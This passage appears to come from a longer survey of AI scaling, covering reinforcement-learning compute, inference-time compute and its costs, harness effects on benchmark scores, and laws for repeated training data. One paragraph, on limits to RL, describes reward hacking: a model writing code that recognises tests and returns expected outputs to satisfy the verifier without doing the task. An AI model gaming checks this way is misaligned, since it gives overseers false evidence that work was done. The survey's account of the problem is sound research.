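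*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where it drew detailed replies. One commenter objected that RL raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. If so, a model with little RL cannot catch up just by reasoning for longer. The commenter asked whether Grok 4 after pretraining alone, given 100 times the inference compute, would match the finished model. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning usable, but answered that developers still have to pay for that reasoning every time the model is used.

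Both can be right, but if so, the exchange rate between RL and inference compute holds only until the older model stops improving with more inference compute. Beyond that point, no amount of inference compute would replace the RL, and a forecaster who used Ord's rate would undervalue RL.

Another commenter questioned the explanation for the slope. If RL extracts 10,000 times less information per token than pretraining, the curve moves sideways on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. RL would have a shallower slope only if its efficiency fell as training proceeded, which would happen if attempts got longer. Ord noted that during the training of DeepSeek-R1, an openly documented reasoning model, the average attempt grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000.

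If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, n, total compute grows as n², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of n, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length. Ord accepted that this could explain much of his finding, though it rests on large assumptions. The commenter expected shorter attempts and better data to bring RL closer to pretraining. He guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, rather than Ord's three times.

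Developers may also be able to avoid paying for long reasoning at every use through distillation, which means training a later model on an earlier one's finished attempts. The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that laboratories keep the records of RL runs and use them in other stages of training. Distillation had side effects in the open experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger one. Qwen, which is from the same family as the larger model, improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on many other tasks. Gemma, which is less closely related to the larger model, got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics.

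Finally, released models can differ in several ways at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Kourabi and Patel believe that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on GPT-4o's base model, which would rule out the base model as a difference. The training tasks and the RL method could still have changed, and gains from a better method can be mistaken for gains from more compute.

### Open experiments on RL compute

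Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study these questions. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 for measurement. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The team then fitted an S-curve to the share of correct attempts, described by its ceiling, midpoint and steepness.

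In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, whereas repeated runs of one recipe varied by about two points. Longer reasoning during training and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed early progress. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute. A plateau in one laboratory's run is therefore weak evidence that RL itself has reached its limit.

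The fitted steepness was about 2 for the team's best recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which is surprisingly high next to Ord's estimate. At that value, going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only four times the compute. Ord's estimate of a 10,000-fold increase corresponds to a steepness of about 0.3.

The two curves most likely differ because they describe different training conditions. Khatri's formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the runs went through the same problems repeatedly. OpenAI may have added harder tasks or allowed longer reasoning during training. Its long, slow improvement would then be a series of shorter ones, each levelling off at a higher point, and the cost of further progress would depend heavily on the supply of tasks. OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this.

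A steep curve also makes the out-of-range test easier to pass. At a steepness of 2, a run has achieved 90% of its possible gain at three times the midpoint compute, so doubling the compute from there mainly tests whether performance stays flat.

Khatri's team fitted its curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested predictions on other subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the mathematics-and-code model levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics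 were reliable for both models, but those for coding and planning were erratic.

The same doubt applies to charts from AI labs. Cheng's team cites Meta's April 2026 claim that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. The middle of an S-curve also looks straight, and training scores don't measure transfer to other tasks.

Agents that play video games provide a much longer out-of-range test. The Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, because the points a game awards do not track learning evenly, so the team compared pairs of agents on the same set of levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Ratings rose by about 240 points in Starpilot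 and 220 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning nearly four games in five.

The law predicted ratings at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments, and the final Craftax agent set a record for that game. But in Craftax the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng's team links this to learning one part of a task holding back learning of the others, and argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. That warning deserves more weight than the successful predictions, because language-model training now covers many kinds of task at once.

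### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt, and pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models beat their base models when both had few attempts, but solved fewer problems when both had many. This suggests that the base models could already find the solutions and that RL had narrowed the search.

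Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that earlier training had been too short. In ProRL, they trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training took 16,000 GPU-hours. In another reply, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison with the base model can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer, because a base model given 1,024 tries may reach the right answer through faulty steps.

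Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, as Yue's team had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of change on a set of programming contests.

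Neither pattern requires a new ability. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts (pass@N) is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1%, pass@1024 is 64%. If RL raises p to 1%, pass@1024 is almost 100%, and if RL lowers p to 0.01%, it is about 10%. The result therefore depends mostly on problems that the base model almost never solves, and a small change in how often the model uses each method it already has can raise or lower pass@1024.

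Cheng's team also counted the distinct approaches each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This suggests that RL may have added new approaches, but 16 answers are a small sample. An approach that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from them 44% of the time.

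The evidence suggests that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from greater reliability, but how much comes from new abilities is still unclear. For many uses the distinction matters less than it seems, because when a task requires every step to be correct, greater reliability at each step can look like a new ability.

Whether the base model limits RL matters more for the long run, because such a limit would tie progress in RL to progress in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this link in chess, using models that first learn from human play and then train with RL. Longer pretraining consistently increased the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. This supports treating pretraining and RL as complements, at least in a small, well-defined setting.

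### What could stop further growth

The first limit is money, and some laboratories are closer to it than others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate that all of Qwen's post-training used about 5% as much compute as its pretraining, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 5%, but they give no source for most such figures. By contrast, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart without numbers in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute.

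If these figures are right, a tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by about 1.4 for a developer at 5% and by 5.5 for xAI. A developer that starts late can therefore report large gains from RL with little added compute, without contradicting Ord. One LessWrong commenter adds that developers may keep raising RL's share even if it yields little per unit of compute, because some skills come only from practice and because natural text for pretraining is running out.

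The second limit is the supply of tasks. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but people or programs have to build most RL tasks. Each task comes with an environment, which is the software where the model acts and the verifier scores it. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments. A copy of a website where models can practise online tasks often costs about $20,000, and they report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, even 500 would cost only $10 million, and developers can reuse them for later models.

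Good tasks for reinforcement learning are scarcer than websites for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel describe how the benchmark SWE-rebench turns public code into tasks. It starts from 450,000 proposed code changes and keeps those that include tests. It then checks that at least one test fails before the change, that every such test passes afterwards, and that nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model. Another method, SWE-smith, produces more tasks from the same code by inserting bugs into working programs. In law, medicine or finance, paid experts often have to write the tasks and the marking criteria.

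A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Developers therefore need harder tasks as well as more of them. Their spending on environments shows that they expect to find such tasks, but no public figures show whether the supply is growing as fast as compute.

The third limit is that models can exploit flaws in the reward. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so a model can learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task. A programming model, for example, might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances" of it in the o1 announcement. Longer training gives a model more chances to discover flaws in the verifier. Written marking criteria are probably easier to exploit than a check of a mathematics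 answer, so the problem may grow as RL moves into less exact subjects. Reward hacking also distorts scaling curves, because a training score can keep rising while the ability it is supposed to measure does not.

### RL against the five tests

RL compute has been scaled over a range easily wide enough to pass the range test. If Ord reads OpenAI's charts correctly, the company increased RL compute about 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and o3.

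There is much less evidence on prediction. In these open experiments on language models, tests beyond the fitted range extrapolate by a factor of two to three, compared with 6.7 in the Apple team's work on benchmark scores in pretraining. The experiments with game-playing agents show that RL can be predictable over a factor of 100 when the environment and the measure are well chosen. No comparable public test exists for a leading laboratory's models.

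Whether RL saturates depends on what the developer holds fixed. With one model and one set of problems, it saturates quickly. Khatri's team found several ways to raise the performance ceiling, but a new scaling dimension would need a steady supply of such improvements, and nobody has published a law for how the ceiling rises with the number or difficulty of tasks.

Gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other tasks, but unevenly. In Khatri's experiments, scores on AIME rose along with scores on the practice problems. With small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the in-house measure kept rising. Cheng trained two models on identical mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model's scores rose while the other's fell.

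Even Ord's figures are less damaging to RL than they first appear when RL is compared with using the same compute for pretraining. Suppose that the gains from the two add up, that each grows with the logarithm of its compute, and that RL's slope is a third as steep, as Ord's millionfold estimate implies. The best plan at every budget is then to use a third as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Each tenfold increase in total compute would yield about a third more than pretraining alone. If pretraining's slope is instead 1.5 to 2 times as steep as RL's, as the LessWrong commenter guesses, it would yield between half and two thirds more. On either estimate, RL would be a modest scaling dimension of its own if the gains add up. They may not if RL mostly brings out what pretraining has already put into the model, and the experiments that could settle this at large scale are unpublished.

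## What does more computing at answer time buy?

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of long reasoning, but that reasoning takes compute every time the model answers. One of OpenAI's two o1 charts showed accuracy rising with this inference compute, which made it a candidate for a separate scaling dimension. In later measurements, scores on some tasks keep rising well past the usual compute budgets, while scores on others hardly move.

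### Three ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more computing at answer time is to let the model reason for longer. Each new token depends on those already written, so the model can work in steps and correct earlier mistakes. A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times independently, then select one answer by a vote among the attempts or with a program that checks them.

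The third way is search guided by a scorer, usually a second model trained to estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The first model writes several possible next steps, the scorer rates them, and the first model continues from the best ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a related method, the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task using a feedback signal.

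These methods fail for different reasons. A long chain of reasoning may never reach an answer, and search is only as good as its scorer. Simple arithmetic explains why repeated attempts have a limit.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The pass@N formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. If p is 5%, at least one answer is right 40% of the time with ten attempts and 99.4% of the time with 100. But a user wants one answer, and if nobody can tell which answers are right, picking one at random succeeds 5% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts. A majority vote can do even worse. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote.

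An imperfect checker recovers part of the benefit of making more attempts. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, about 84% of the answers it accepts are right. On a harder problem, where that chance is 0.1%, only 9% are, because the model produces far more wrong answers for every right one. Harder problems therefore need a better checker as well as more attempts.

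### The experiments of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several orders of magnitude. For any single problem, the chance of at least one right attempt rises much more steeply, from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. The slow rise in coverage therefore comes from averaging over problems with very different values of p, the chance that a single attempt is right. The fitted formula has the same form as the Apple team's formula for benchmark scores, with the number of attempts in place of training compute.

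On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with up to 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The DeepSeek model's lead came entirely from the extra attempts, so it doesn't show that the model was stronger. The 56% counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, and a programmer with a new bug would first have to write such tests.

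Without a checker, most of the gain disappeared. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the share of problems that a small Llama 3 model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown's team tried three ways of selecting an answer, using votes and a scoring model, and the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Automatic checkers also made mistakes. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

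*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested guided search on MATH with one of Google's PaLM 2 models. With few attempts, search clearly beat picking the highest-scoring of several independent answers. As the budget grew towards 256 attempts, the advantage shrank and often reversed, apparently because search found solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some ended in repetitive, empty steps. The most elaborate form of search generally did worst, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

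Choosing the method according to a question's difficulty matched the performance of the simpler approach with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which Snell's team made 2,048 attempts per question. The team also compared a smaller model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, but on the hardest ones, using the compute for pretraining worked better.

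Later work also found that the best strategy depends on the circumstances. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, helped by guided search, beat one with 405 billion on a subset of MATH, but that the best strategy varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models and found none that was best everywhere. For a given type of model, however, the score of the best strategy kept rising with more computing.

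### Where the curves flatten

On easy problems, longer reasoning soon stops helping. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics and a subset of MATH stayed flat from 256 reasoning tokens upwards, the smallest budget tested. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy never stabilized because some attempts failed to reach a conclusion at any budget.

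The UK AI Security Institute has measured leading models over a much wider range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the usual budget, and the last column converts that gain into a rate per tenfold increase in the budget.

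| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
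| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little only because its token budget grew by just over a third. They improved at a rate close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models that the institute tested on hacking exercises were also still improving at their limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain of the large gains because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

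These curves also count a problem as solved if any submission was right, so they partly measure coverage. When McFadyen's team counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if it didn't. Outside an exam, a model can get this feedback only when something can check its answers.

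The team then compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Using ten runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Starting again helps little on a problem that requires many dependent steps.

Newer models also kept improving up to larger token budgets on FrontierMath, while the two oldest levelled off early. Training and inference compute therefore seem to be complements, with better models benefiting from more tokens. A plateau measured on last year's model is weak evidence of where the next one will level off.

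### A cost that recurs with every use

Inference compute adds to the cost of each answer, so it is much cheaper to use on a few valuable questions than to improve a mass product. Suppose a model will answer ten billion requests at one cent each. Spending another $100 million on training adds one cent per answer. Making the model reason ten times as long adds nine cents per answer, or $900 million. If only a thousand requests need the longer reasoning, it adds $90.

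Ord expects this burden to grow because he thinks RL helps mainly through longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter commentary, accepts much of this but doubts that the burden will last. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year.

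The author estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. The author adds that the trend might slow, because models may need a minimum size to be capable agents, or mislead, because small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

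*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured two opposing cost trends, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME problems. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but there were too few data to rule out no improvement. Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

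Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach's team, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Ord's concern therefore applies to the most capable models at any given moment, while the reply applies to any fixed level of ability. A forecaster should expect a new ability to be expensive at first and should forecast its wide use separately. Prices for the best models could also stop falling for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of computing would raise those prices while cheaper models caught up.

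*The Price of Progress* also links about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond to higher spending. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of the test fixed cuts the yearly improvement by 48%. But in a separate sample of the seven record-setting models, holding cost fixed made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and money, so "half" is a rough estimate. The link with spending was much weaker for mathematics and software.

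Bills may also be rising for a more benign reason, which is that models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. If one model costs $5 to do a job that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor costs $50 to do a $1,000 job, the bill has risen tenfold but AI is as competitive with human labour as before.

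The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* suggests that the cost of such tasks may be growing even faster than their length. Redwood Research, however, found that for tasks at each model's time horizon, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

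*Think Fast* (2026) offers some support for Ord, reporting that tasks which take people ten times as long need about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. At constant token prices, AI's cost relative to human labor would rise by half with each tenfold increase in task length. Redwood Research, however, found that among tasks models completed, longer ones did not have a higher relative cost. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord notes that a benchmark that ignores cost might not reveal the problem he describes, and he expects noticeable slowing from 2027. The capped trend does take cost into account, so it is the strongest evidence so far that higher spending per task has not driven the growth in time horizons.

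### One model, two scores

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can change a score as much as a new model can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at four of the six reasoning settings.

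| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper at every setting, so a larger budget cannot explain the higher score. In the Standard harness, the highest setting cost about half as much as the lowest, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves. A chart that used the reasoning setting to represent compute would therefore be misleading.

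OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, widely compared that score with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but about 40% of the apparent 92-point gap came from the change of harness and reasoning setting. Comparing the two models on the Provider Adapter would also require a score for Sol there.

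ARC Prize now reports both scores because one compares models under identical conditions and the other measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. For a claim about scaling, a better harness counts as an efficiency gain, which may be large but which a developer cannot keep increasing tenfold.

### Inference compute against the five tests

Inference compute easily passes the range test. Brown's team increased the number of attempts 10,000-fold, and McFadyen's team found gains at token budgets well above the usual ones.

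The evidence for prediction is weaker. Brown's team fitted its formula to curves it had already measured, and one model's results on formal proofs clearly did not fit it. Small samples also limit any forecast. If 100 attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success per attempt might be 0.1% or zero. If it is 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem, but if it is zero, no number of attempts would.

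Extra attempts cost far less than training a better model when there are only a few questions, the model sometimes gets them right, and there is a way to check the answers. Training is usually the better investment for questions the model never gets right, or for billions of routine answers.

Results vary most on where gains stop and whether they carry over between tasks. Gains stop by 256 tokens on school mathematics but continue at 50 million tokens on hacking exercises, and a HealthBench forecast based on the slope measured on FrontierMath would be badly wrong. Inference compute is best treated as a scaling dimension for long tasks and for tasks with a reliable checker, over a range that grows as models improve. A forecast that relies on it should state the budget per task as well as the expected score.

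## Do data curation and synthetic data add a dimension?

Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both build on a base model, which takes text to train. When new text runs out, making the model larger can lower the loss only so far. Developers can respond by choosing text more carefully, training on it more than once, or having a model write more of it. Most of these methods either make training more efficient or make the supply of text last longer, so they extend pretraining without adding a dimension. Generating problems whose answers a program can check might add one, but the public evidence is thin.

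### How much text is left

The usual reference is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI published in June 2024. It puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they took to hold about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate for the index is 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text.

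The largest training sets of 2024 had roughly 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock around 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, slightly ahead of this trend.

The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. At the ratio that minimises training compute, the stock is enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. But a forum post, *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), calculates that a run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP would need 260 trillion tokens at 60 tokens per parameter.

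Forecasts of this limit have been wrong before. In 2022 the Epoch group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It later moved the date to 2028, mainly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can train models as well as books and scientific papers do, and that repeating text does less harm than expected. Progress would also continue for a while after the limit is reached. With the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still give the equivalent of up to a further 100-fold increase in compute before the gains level off.

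### What a repeated token is worth

The standard law for repeated text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). It replaces the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number:

D_eff = U · [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the number of extra epochs, meaning passes over the text after the first. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. Lecture slides by Lyu (2026) give the fitted value as about 15.4, which leads to these figures:

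| Epochs | Worth, in epochs of fresh text | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 58% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.2% |

The journal version (Muennighoff, Rush and Barak, 2025) draws on 400 training runs and reports that training on the same text for up to four epochs gives nearly the same loss as training on fresh text. Under its scaling law, repetition can make a dataset worth at most about 16 times its size in fresh text, and most of that gain takes a great deal of compute.

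The law is flawed because it allows repeats to become worthless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), Muennighoff's team knew of the discrepancy and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

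Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest of their three versions is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + r))^β + P·r·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is the only new constant. In the four-parameter version, each additional epoch can also increase the penalty by more than the one before.

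Lovelace's team then trained the model that each law predicted would be best, which is a better test than comparing fits. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, Chinchilla's law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the model reached a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, for a perplexity of 19.3. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, for a perplexity of 17.7. With half the compute, the models chosen by the two older laws had reached 19.0 and 18.7, so doubling the compute made the result worse under either law.

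*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats directly, by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, the largest ratio tested. Developers who train small models on a lot of text can therefore repeat it more often than the usual advice of four epochs suggests.

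Chai and Xiong's results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With the text held fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one, but it hardly changed when unique text grew in proportion to the model. Replaying each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the whole run, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer).

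Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use a different formula, in which the loss can never exceed that of a model that has learned nothing, L0:

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

T counts all training examples, including repeats. The three terms in h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. In out-of-range tests on compute and unique data, this formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases. It also implies that any fixed dataset has a best model size, and that models larger than this do worse even with unlimited compute.

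### Spending more compute on the same text

That limit depends on the training recipe. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues retuned it for every model size and found that their largest models did best with over 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, loss kept falling as models grew, even at 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio recommends.

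Kim's team assumed unlimited compute and asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text. The best result from the standard recipe was 3.75. With retuned weight decay, the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 as model size goes to infinity. The team then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The projected loss is 3.17 when both the number of models and their size go to infinity. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to match 3.17.

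The projections rely on curves fitted to the results of other fits, but the measured gains are not much smaller. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text. Training them for 16 epochs each, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Compute can therefore replace text, but inefficiently, since a developer with enough fresh text could use the same compute to train one model on 100 times as much text.

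The gain also does not appear to grow with the dataset. Across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted data exponents of all three recipes were between 0.23 and 0.24, and their floors were close together. If the exponents and floors are equal, the saving in text is a constant factor, which is an efficiency gain. A factor of 5.17 would cover less than two years of growth at 2.4-fold a year, assuming it holds for datasets more than 20,000 times larger.

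Architecture can help as well. In a test with 100 million tokens and ten epochs, Chen and colleagues found that a standard transformer needed 2.2 times as much compute to match one that applies the same block of layers several times. Reusing layers adds depth without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

### Can choosing better data beat a power law?

Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that data curation can add a dimension if developers remove the right examples. Most new examples repeat what a model has already learned, which is why random data give ever smaller returns. For example, suppose a learner has to locate a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled as above or below it. After 10 random examples, the interval that could contain the threshold is still about 0.18 wide on average, and its width shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number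 of examples. If each example instead falls in the middle of the remaining interval, the width halves every time, so the error falls exponentially and the interval is less than 0.001 wide after 10 examples.

But somebody has to find those 10 examples, and a pool of random numbers needs about a thousand members before it is likely to contain one close to each midpoint. The error still follows a power law in the size of the pool. In Sorscher's analysis too, developers have to keep a smaller share of the data as the pool grows, and they need a reliable score for how informative each example is. With little data, it is better to keep the easy examples instead.

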